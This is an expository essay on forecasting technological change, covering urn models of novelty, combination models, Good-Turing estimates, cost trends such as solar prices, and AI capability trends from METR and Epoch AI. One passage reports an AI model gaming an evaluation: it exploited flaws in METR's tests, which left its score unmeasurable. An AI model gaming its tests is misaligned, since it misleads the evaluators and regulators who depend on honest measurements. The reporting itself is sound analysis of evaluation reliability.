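### The urn with triggering

These series are only assumptions about the hazard rate. A better model would start from how one invention leads to another. The best-known attempt, *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013), adapts an urn model that the mathematician George Pólya studied in 1930. The paper uses it to represent the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", which is everything one step away from what already exists. Online video sharing, for instance, was not adjacent to a world with internet connections of 14.4 kilobits per second. Kauffman holds that nobody can list future possibilities in advance. The urn model doesn't need such a list, because it adds balls of new colours without specifying what the colours represent.

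The urn starts with N₀ balls, each of a different colour, and every step follows the same rule:

- Draw a ball at random, record its colour, and put it back with ρ more balls of that colour.
- If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a colour that has never been in the urn.

The added copies make familiar things more likely to recur, as people return to a song they like or a technique that works. The added colours represent the possibilities that a novelty opens up.

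An urn starts with two balls, one red and one blue, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1. Each draw adds two more balls of the drawn colour, and the first draw of any colour also adds two colours not yet in the urn. A short run might go as follows.

| Draw | Colour | Balls of colours already drawn | Balls of colours not yet drawn | Chance that the next colour is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 2 | 100% |
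| 1 | Red (new) | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | Red | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| 3 | Green (new) | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 4 | Red | 10 | 4 | 29% |

Green entered the urn only because someone drew red, so no one could have drawn green before red. During the run, the number of untried colours doubled from two to four, but the chance of drawing one fell from 100 to 29 per cent. Novelties can therefore become less frequent even as the range of possibilities grows.

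The run also shows how exchangeability can fail. After the first red, the chance of drawing red and then a new colour is 1/2 × 3/8, or 3/16. The chance of the opposite order is 1/2 × 3/10, or 3/20. Laplace's rule requires these to be equal. *Taylor's law in innovation processes* (Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the model that gives new colours fewer copies, so that every draw adds the same total number of balls. Sequences from this version remain exchangeable, even though each novelty still triggers others.

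### How fast novelty arrives

After n draws that have shown D distinct colours, the urn holds N₀ + ρn + (ν + 1)D balls, of which N₀ + νD are of untried colours. The chance that the next draw gives a new colour is the fraction of balls whose colours are untried. When n is large and D is much smaller than n, this chance is close to (ν/ρ) × (D/n). Each 1 per cent increase in the number of draws then increases the number of colours by ν/ρ per cent, so D grows in proportion to n^(ν/ρ). In the example above, the exponent is 1/2, so doubling the number of colours takes four times as many draws.

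Other values of ρ and ν give other laws. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) and the 2020 paper derive them for long runs.

| Balance of copies and new colours | Distinct colours after n draws | Share of draws that are new |
|---|---|---|
| ν = 0 (a new colour only replaces itself) | (N₀/ρ) × ln n | Falls towards zero as 1/n |
| ν less than ρ | Proportional to n^(ν/ρ) | Falls towards zero more slowly |
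| ν = ρ | ν/(ν + 1) × n/ln n | Falls towards zero as 1/ln n |
| ν greater than ρ | (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1) × n | Settles at (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1) |

In all four cases new colours keep appearing forever, even where their share of the draws shrinks to zero. The condition on sums applies to novelty here as it did to catastrophe. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a variant in which the chance of novelty falls as 1/n² during a stretch without discoveries. Those chances have a finite sum, so there is a positive probability that innovation stops permanently.

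Even someone who knows the rule cannot predict a particular run closely. When ν is less than ρ, early luck has permanent effects, because a few extra novelties at the start bring in new colours, which lead to further novelties. In the exchangeable version with the values used above, formulas from Tria and colleagues imply that the standard deviation of the number of colours stays at about 42 per cent of the average, however long the runs last. If novelties arrived independently, the spread would shrink relative to the average as the run grew.

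Tria and colleagues compared the urn model with four records: words in texts, songs and artists in an online music service, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags on photographs and files. In all four, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the record's length, with an exponent below one. The exponent was about 0.44 for a collection of books from Project Gutenberg. They then shuffled each record. Related items were more tightly clustered in the original order than in the shuffled one, as expected if one novelty prompts another. The model reproduced this clustering only after they added a preference for drawing colours related to the last one drawn.

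*The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) later found that new pairs and triplets of items, including concepts in scientific articles, follow the same growth law. In *Interacting Innovation Processes* (2023), Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti linked several urns so that a novelty in one adds colours to the others. Their model matched data from Reddit and Project Gutenberg.

Most of these records have little to do with technology. Hearing a forty-year-old song for the first time counts as a novelty, for example, even though nobody has invented anything. Many processes other than triggering could produce a power law with an exponent below one, so the growth curve alone is weak evidence for triggering. The bunching is better evidence, but it shows only that new things come in related groups.

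### Combination and ageing

Another family of models is based on the idea that inventors mostly combine existing inventions. With N inventions there are roughly N²/2 pairs, so if every pair is equally likely to yield a new invention, the rate of invention is proportional to N². The number of inventions would then grow faster than exponentially and become infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

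Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, asked when this would happen if old inventions gradually fell out of use. Let each new invention combine k earlier ones, and let the usefulness of an invention decline as a power γ of the number of inventions made since. The rate of invention is then proportional to N^(k(1 − γ)), and growth is explosive when the exponent exceeds one, which means

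k > 1/(1 − γ).

With no ageing, combining two inventions at a time is enough to produce an explosion. If the ageing parameter γ is 0.5, pairs produce only exponential growth, and an explosion requires combining more than two inventions. If γ is 0.6, pairs produce slower than exponential growth, but combining three at a time still produces an explosion.

The result changes if usefulness declines exponentially instead, because sufficiently old inventions then become practically useless. Inventors work with a recent stock of roughly constant size, so the number of workable combinations stops growing and inventions accumulate at a steady rate, however many ingredients each one needs. Solé and colleagues show that growth in this case can look explosive for a long time before it settles down, so an observer in the early phase could not tell from the curve alone whether it would settle down.

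Researchers fitted the explosive version of the growth law to US patents filed from 1980 to 2010 and got a singularity in 2027, when the number of patents would become infinite. No patent office can process infinitely many applications, so the fit implies that the growth law will break down before then. Patents followed different laws in earlier periods, growing exponentially during the industrial revolution and more slowly for much of the following century, and the researchers warned that it was hard to choose which period to fit. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) finds no singularity in US patents and concludes that a combination model must include ageing to match them.

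Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, added chance to the process and allowed inventions to disappear, as harness shops did after the car. In their model, the stock of inventions either dies out or explodes. One example, without disappearances, starts with ten items and explodes after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. Growing from ten items to twenty takes about 67 units, but once there are a hundred, the explosion is only about 47 units away. Extending the early trend would therefore badly underestimate later growth. Someone who knew the model's rule could predict the time of the explosion to within about 5 per cent, but nobody knows the corresponding rule for technology.

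The choice between these models affects the hazard rate even if the models don't account for danger. Suppose every invention has the same small chance of being a black ball. The yearly hazard rate is then constant if invention is steady and rises if invention grows exponentially. If growth is explosive, a black ball would be certain before the date of the singularity. A 1-in-a-million chance per invention could therefore be negligible or fatal, depending on how quickly old ideas go out of use.

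### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can estimate the chance of a novelty without any model of how novelties arise. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone draws 1,000 coloured balls from an urn, and 40 of the colours come up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next ball will be a new colour is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent.

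If the draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, any of the 1,000 could equally well have been the last. The last draw showed a new colour only if its colour appeared nowhere else among the 1,000. That is true of 40 draws, so the chance is 40 in 1,000. This argument is attractive for technology because it doesn't require a list of the colours still in the urn, and no such list exists for future inventions. But it can fail where each novelty changes the urn, as in the original urn with triggering, because the draws may then not be exchangeable.

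Anyone applying the method to invention has to decide what counts as a colour. Every invention is new by definition, so if each is its own colour, every colour has come up once and the estimate is 100 per cent. The method becomes informative only when inventions are grouped into kinds, and finer grouping raises the estimate because more kinds then have a single member.

Even a perfect estimate of novelty would not be enough to estimate danger. The chance that the next draw is a new black ball is the chance that it is new multiplied by the chance that a new colour is black. Suppose the 1,000 draws showed 200 distinct colours, none of them black. Applying Laplace's rule to the colours gives 1/202 for the second factor, and multiplying this by the 4 per cent chance of a new colour gives about 1 in 5,000. The 4 per cent comes from the data, but the 1/202 depends on the same uniform prior that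 made the estimates in the previous section so unstable. Colours in these models are only labels, so exchanging "penicillin" and "nerve gas" throughout the record would leave every growth law and every Good-Turing estimate unchanged.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports 2,393 yearly forecasts, covering 2005 to 2023, of whether the frontier of some capability would advance. A model with four measures of the frontier's history ranked the cases better in most years than one that also had twenty indicators of the products on the market. When the larger model predicted a high chance of an advance, its estimate also tended to be too high. The past timing of advances evidently helps predict their future timing, and adding market data did not improve the forecasts.

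### Suspense and surprise

Some new combinations of technologies are easier to predict than others. Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, measured this using nearly 8.9 million US patents issued up to 2015. The patent office had sorted the patents under 438 technology codes, which make 95,703 possible pairs. For each year, the researchers scored every pair by how common the two codes were and how similar the patents using them were. They counted a pair as a predicted connection if it scored above 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

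A new connection counts as suspenseful if its score passed the threshold at some time before a patent first joined the two codes, and as surprising if its score was below the threshold in the year before. Of the 63,696 pairs that inventors had connected by 2015, 53,533 were suspenseful and 16,723 were surprising. Both labels apply to 9,131 pairs, whose scores passed the threshold but had fallen below it again by the year before the connection. The other 7,592 surprising connections, 12 per cent of all the connected pairs, had never passed the threshold beforehand.

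The 88 per cent success rate overstates how well the model predicts. The score is a yearly ranking, so the threshold flags roughly the top third of pairs, and a pair needs to pass it only once in many decades. At any time, about 20,000 flagged pairs had not yet been connected. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their model produces many false alarms and has trouble with timing. A regulator with the list would know which pairs to watch but have little idea when they might be connected. Kwon and colleagues also count a pair as connected after a single patent, whereas *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) counts a pair of codes only when they occur together significantly more often than expected by chance.

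Surprising connections were more common in fields such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and suspenseful connections were more common in mechanical engineering. Suspenseful connections were more likely than average to be among the most cited after ten years and had a higher market value, and both that likelihood and the value increased with the length of the wait. Surprising connections did worse on average, but their results varied more and a few led to breakthroughs. Thomas Edison made 153 new connections, 78 of them surprising, and Nikola Tesla made 50, 33 of them surprising.

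Inventions that nobody anticipates may still be important. Citations and market value measure how other inventors and investors judged a patent, and a cheap weapon might score poorly on both. The averages also hide the rare cases that matter most for catastrophe. The method can detect only connections between existing codes, so an invention that fits none of the 438 codes counts as neither suspense nor surprise.

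## Forecasting the cost and performance of existing technologies

Forecasting becomes much easier once a technology is on sale. Forecasters already know what it is, and once they have several years of prices, they can extrapolate from them. Such forecasts also help regulators assess danger, because a moderately harmful technology can become more dangerous as it gets cheaper. For example, a regulator worried about uranium enrichment would like to know when a small group could afford a plant.

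Forecasters mostly use one of two rules. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology changes by a constant percentage each year:

p_t = p₀ × e^(μt),

where p₀ is the cost at the start, p_t is the cost t years later, and μ is the rate of change, or drift. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year.

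Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, predicts cost from experience rather than time. Under the law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total made so far) doubles. Cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to a power ω. If ω is −0.38, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or about 0.77, a fall of 23 per cent.

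Neither law applies to everything. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and ended roughly where it began. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far someone could have relied on trends like the solar one before knowing how they would turn out.

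### A random walk with drift

The obvious method is to draw the best-fitting line through the logarithm of past costs and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If solar panels are cheaper this year than the line implies, the forecaster expects their price to rise back to it.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

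where n_t is a random shock with variance K². The shocks are permanent. If a factory finds a cheaper process, next year's cost starts from the new, lower level. To make a forecast, one takes the latest cost and applies the average yearly change from the past.

Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. The first is that new shocks arrive. Over τ years, their variances add up to τK². The second is that the forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it from m past yearly changes. The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Adding the two gives

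expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes and a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 5, so both sources of error contribute equally. At twenty years it is 20 + 80. The typical error is then ten times the noise of a single year, and most of it comes from not knowing the drift. With 33 past changes, the twenty-year total falls from 100 to 32. A longer history reduces only the second term, so the total stays above 20 however much data is available.

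The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record. This makes the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. The factor is 2 for five past changes and 1.07 for 33.

### Forecasting the past

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost series for chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement, about three-quarters of them chemicals. For each one, they took the six years of costs up to some past date and used only those to forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

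An error of 30 per cent is large for polystyrene but small for a hard drive, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own estimated volatility and by how much the formula predicts errors will grow over that horizon. If all the technologies follow the same kind of random walk, the rescaled errors should fall on a single curve called Student's t, which is like a bell curve with thicker tails.

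When the model treated cost shocks as independent from year to year, the actual squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Cost shocks tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond carried a fraction θ of the random component of each year's change over into the next year. At θ = 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones at horizons of three to twenty years but were a little too small at one and two years. The errors of different technologies then fell along the expected curve.

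Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it made the errors match, so the fit is less impressive than a prediction made in advance. When they estimated θ from each series separately, the average was only about 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. Still, adjusting one number could easily have failed to produce a fit at all twenty horizons, so the result is good evidence about how quickly uncertainty grows with time. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. They would be surprised if every technology had the same θ, but most of the series are too short to estimate separate values.

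At long horizons, costs also fell slightly more slowly than forecast. This bias could easily be due to chance for forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, there is some evidence that it is real, but the evidence comes from fewer technologies.

A bigger difficulty is that Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record, including the years they then forecast, to decide which technologies were improving and remove the rest. A forecaster in 1960 could not have removed the technologies whose progress was about to stop. The test therefore measures how accurate trend forecasts are for technologies that kept improving, and it probably overstates how accurate they would be for a technology picked without hindsight.

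The technologies that improve fastest are also the hardest to forecast. Across the 53 series, yearly volatility rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. The cost of geothermal electricity fell steadily by about 5 per cent a year, and the formula gives a five-year forecast with a 95 per cent range of only about 15 per cent either way. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of more than half each year, but very unevenly, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly a factor of 300 in either direction. A regulator would most want to foresee rapidly falling costs, but a precise central forecast of them would be misleading.

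### The solar forecast, eleven years on

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules (the panels themselves, without installation) from 2013. Their record gave 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With shocks carrying over, the variance of the forecast is

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

Over the seventeen years from 2013 to 2030, the logarithm of the price is expected to fall by 1.7, with a standard deviation of 1.03. The price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 only if it ended up about 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

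A regulator can use the same formula to estimate when a price is likely to cross some threshold. Suppose solar modules would begin to displace a rival technology once they cost a third as much as in 2013. The formula gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2018 and an even chance by 2024. Someone who wanted early warning of a dangerous capability could start preparing when the chance of it reached 10 per cent instead of waiting until it was even.

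For 2024, the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.1), or about $0.27 in 2013 dollars. The standard deviation is 0.77, and two standard deviations either side give a 95 per cent range of $0.06 to $1.28.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the actual prices. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) gives average prices for several kinds of module sold in Europe. The table converts them to 2013 dollars, assuming that US prices in general rose by a third between 2013 and 2024. The last column shows how much of the forecast's probability lay below each price.

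| Module type | 2024 average, 2024 dollars per watt | In 2013 dollars | Forecast probability of a lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | $0.08 | $0.06 | 3% |
| Mainstream | $0.13 | $0.10 | 9% |
| High efficiency | $0.19 | $0.15 | 21% |
| Bifacial (collects light on both sides) | $0.27 | $0.20 | 35% |

All four prices fall within the range, and all are below the median. For mainstream modules, the median was almost three times the actual price, which had fallen by about 18 per cent a year since 2013, compared with the 10 per cent the trend implied. An outcome at least this far from the median, in either direction, should happen about one time in five, so this result gives little reason to reject the model.

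The cheapest modules fall just inside the forecast range, and only because Farmer and Lafond chose the larger carry-over (θ). With θ at 0.25, the range would have started at $0.07 and excluded them. The industry's own figures are also near the lower edge. A report on its ITRPV technology roadmap, reposted by Human Progress, put module prices at about $0.09 a watt at the end of 2025, up about a cent in a year. That implies about $0.08 at the end of 2024, or $0.06 in 2013 dollars.

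The two records match imperfectly because Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices from market research firms, while IRENA's figures come from a European trading platform. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins them into one series, with Farmer and Lafond's data for 2004 to 2009 and IRENA's from 2010, and explains that it uses European prices because little other data is available. This is also a test of only one technology. Farmer and Lafond picked solar when its price had been falling for decades, and a forecaster who chose another technology in 2013 might have done much worse.

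The price reached its 2024 level less smoothly than the model implies. In IRENA's data, the average European price of mainstream modules rose by about 6 per cent in both 2021 and 2022, fell by 25 per cent in 2023 and then halved in 2024. The logarithm of the price fell by 0.72 in 2024, while the trend predicted a fall of 0.10. That gap is more than four times the yearly volatility of 0.15, and would occur less than once in ten thousand years if shocks followed a bell curve. European prices for one kind of module are presumably more volatile than a world average, and Farmer and Lafond found little sign of unusually large shocks in their data. Even so, the model seems better at forecasting a price a decade ahead than at ruling out a sudden change next year.

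IRENA attributes the fall mainly to overproduction in China, which left large unsold stocks and pushed some small suppliers into insolvency. Some of the drop may therefore reflect shrinking profits instead of better technology. Clean-technology prices were approaching the cost of production by 2025, according to an IRENA announcement in North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*. Prices can't stay below that cost for long, so this source of decline is limited. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that module prices stayed fairly stable from 2025 to early 2026.

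The two ways of extending a trend now give different forecasts for solar prices. If the price follows a fixed trend line, the mainstream price should return towards $0.15 by 2030, in 2013 dollars, whereas a random walk starting from the 2024 price of $0.10 gives about $0.05. Dardour and Zamora (2026), in IRENA's next cost report, expect renewable costs to keep falling until 2035, but less dramatically than before, which would put the solar price somewhere between the two forecasts.

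How far ahead such a forecast is useful depends on how much error the decision can tolerate. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95 per cent range for solar costs that stays within a factor of three of the median for about six years and reaches a factor of a hundred after about fifty. Even the fifty-year range is doubtful, because for most purposes they tested forecasts only up to twenty years ahead, and they cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over longer periods.

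### Whether time or production lowers the cost

A government can do little about a technology's costs if they fall simply because time passes, as in Moore's law, but it can influence them if they fall because factories gain experience, as in Wright's law. In the second case, it can speed up a useful technology by buying more of it, or keep a dangerous one expensive by limiting how much anyone makes.

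*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws on 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which there was no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. The procedure was the same as before, except that the Wright's law forecasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have had. Even with this advantage, they were only slightly more accurate. When one law gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar error in the same direction.

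Moore's law and Wright's law agree because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, Wright's law predicts that the logarithm of cost will change by ωr each year, which is Moore's law with drift μ = ωr. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues measured r as 0.318 and ω as −0.380. The product is −0.121, the same as the drift they measured directly.

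Cumulative production is especially steady because it is a running total. A bad year may halve a factory's output, but it barely affects that total. Separating the effects of time and experience would require technologies whose cumulative production sometimes surged and sometimes stalled, and these are rare.

Other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier test by Alberth in which experience curves were far more accurate than time trends. They also cite work by Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. Lower costs can also increase production, because a lower price leads people to buy more. Lafond and colleagues conclude that the link between cost and cumulative production is well established but that its cause is not.

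A regulator should be cautious about relying on Wright's law to slow a dangerous technology. Most of the evidence for the law comes from periods of steady growth in production, which a cap would interrupt, so the law's past accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of a cap. If research or progress in neighbouring industries is lowering the cost, the cap might achieve very little. The case for subsidizing a protective technology has the same weakness, but a mistake would do less harm, since the subsidy would at least pay for more of the technology.

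Forecasts from Wright's law also need a forecast of production. For their solar forecast, Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production would keep growing by about 37 per cent a year, although most experts at the time expected growth to slow. The size of the learning effect is also uncertain. The estimated improvement per doubling of cumulative production ranges from about 5 per cent for wind turbines to more than 80 per cent for milk and cars, although the highest figures partly reflect how Lafond and colleagues estimated production from before their records began. For solar, they found 23 per cent, while IRENA gives 33.8 per cent as of 2024. The two figures come from different data, but the recent collapse in prices probably explains part of the difference.

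### Nuclear power and the technologies left out

The thirteen series that Farmer and Lafond removed include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. Most showed no clear trend, but the cost of nuclear electricity rose. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar power both date from the 1950s. Since then, solar modules have become more than two thousand times cheaper, while the cost of electricity from new American reactors has generally increased by a factor of two or three.

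Farmer and Lafond cite work by Cooper showing that experts consistently underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. The persistence of this error is more worrying than its size, because forecasters had many chances to correct it. Farmer and Lafond suggest that expert forecasts suffer from vested interests, shared information and a tendency to follow other experts. They recommend using trends alongside expert opinion, partly because anyone can check how accurate a trend method has been.

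A trend forecast would have correctly predicted that nuclear costs would rise. In Farmer and Lafond's twenty years of nuclear data, the logarithm of cost rose by an average of 0.13 a year, with a volatility of 0.22. Applying their formula to these figures gives an 87 per cent chance that costs will be higher ten years later. But the 95 per cent range runs from about a third of the starting cost to 37 times that cost, which is too wide to be useful for planning a power station. Their test also does not show whether such a range is reliable, because it excluded every technology that was getting more expensive.

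Part of the rise in the price of nuclear power came from making reactors cleaner and safer, so a higher price can accompany less danger. Prices can also mislead when a product's quality changes. Television sets, for example, improved greatly over the years the data cover. Farmer and Lafond wanted to correct for such changes, but it would have taken too much work, and dropping every questionable series would have left them with very little data.

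Lafond and colleagues warn of another bias in the data, which come from published studies of experience curves. Researchers are more likely to write such studies about products that became cheaper, so the original 66 series were not a representative sample of technologies. A regulator with only a few years of prices for a new technology can't tell whether it will behave like solar modules or like nuclear power. She can estimate a drift from those years, but she can't use the test to find the probability that the improvement will continue at all.

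The method needs several years of prices or some other regular measurement, such as the AI test scores that forecasters extend into trend lines. With such a record, forecasters can estimate when an existing device will become affordable to more people, but not how many of them would misuse it or how much damage they would do. For instance, engineers can't use nuclear prices to estimate how often reactors will have accidents, so they have to use other means. Price forecasts also matter less when a dangerous invention is cheap from the start. The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would have cost very little as soon as someone thought of it, before there were any prices to extend.

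## AI progress as a test of forecasting

AI is one of the few fast-changing technologies whose performance has been measured regularly. Researchers have given successive AI models the same kinds of tests for years, and the scores have risen steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate from them. If trends can give regulators the information they need about any technology, they should be able to do so for AI.

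### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, including most of the longest, it has only an estimate. A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If a task takes a human t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the curve described by METR (2026) amounts to

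chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 per cent time horizon of about 12 hours. But it succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file. The curve through these two points has a slope (β) of about 0.6 and gives a 10 per cent chance of success on a task of about 480 hours. A company that wants to leave the model unsupervised cares about the 70 minutes. A regulator worried about network break-ins might care more about the 480 hours, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. The 480-hour figure is an extrapolation, since none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

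The horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are those of a capable newcomer, not someone who already knows the project. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

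### One year ahead at three speeds

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on where the series starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from an enlarged set of tasks, with three doubling times. The table uses each doubling time to project Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon one year ahead and to find when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Start of the series | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
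|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 208 hours | January 2027 |

The highest forecast for February 2027 is almost five times the lowest, but the predicted dates for reaching a month of work all fall within about thirteen months. Such forecasts can help a regulator who must have rules ready before models reach some level, but they are much less useful to one who needs to know what models will be able to do on a given date.

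These growth rates were calculated before METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less, so the corrected rates should be somewhat lower. The 12-hour figure already includes the fix.

The choice of tasks matters more. When METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. The new set lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new set is better but measures something slightly different.

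Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from later models passing through this easy range. This can't explain all of the acceleration, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour. The best models reached 12 hours a year later, a doubling about every hundred days.

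Errors in the human times have little effect on the estimated growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain time estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which on these trends would move a forecast date by between three and a half and eight months. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that has not been tested.

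### Beyond the longest tasks

Nobody could have scored the three forecasts using the tests they were based on. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Even the slowest of the three trends passes 16 hours within three months of the starting point.

Measurements near that limit were already imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR keeps most of its tasks secret, and using only the secret ones cuts the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference comes from a few research-engineering tasks that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the gap just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the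 estimate.

The next measurement was less reliable because the model cheated. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Counting those attempts as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than twenty, far more than the choice among the three growth rates does over a year.

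METR has since published new capability evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models lagged on judgement, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Researchers can now check forecasts of time horizons above 16 hours, but on different tasks from those used to measure the trend, and an earlier change of tasks shifted the measured growth rate by a fifth.

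### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by combining the results of many tests into one scale, so a model that has mastered the easy tests can still raise its score on the hard ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, in September 2026.

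Epoch AI estimated growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, using data up to December 2025. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual figure. But growth before April 2024 was only about half as fast, and nothing in the earlier scores indicated that it would speed up. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from GPT-4 would have expected about 153 by September 2026, roughly a year's progress too low at the newer rate.

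Released models may also give a misleading picture of the pace. METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration appears once the company's unreleased models are included. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. A regulator without access to the company would therefore have the steady trend in public models and a disputed claim that this trend is out of date.

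An index score also has no everyday meaning, unlike a horizon of 43 hours, which at least describes a kind of work. No one can tell from a score of 166 whether a model can find a flaw in a bank's software.

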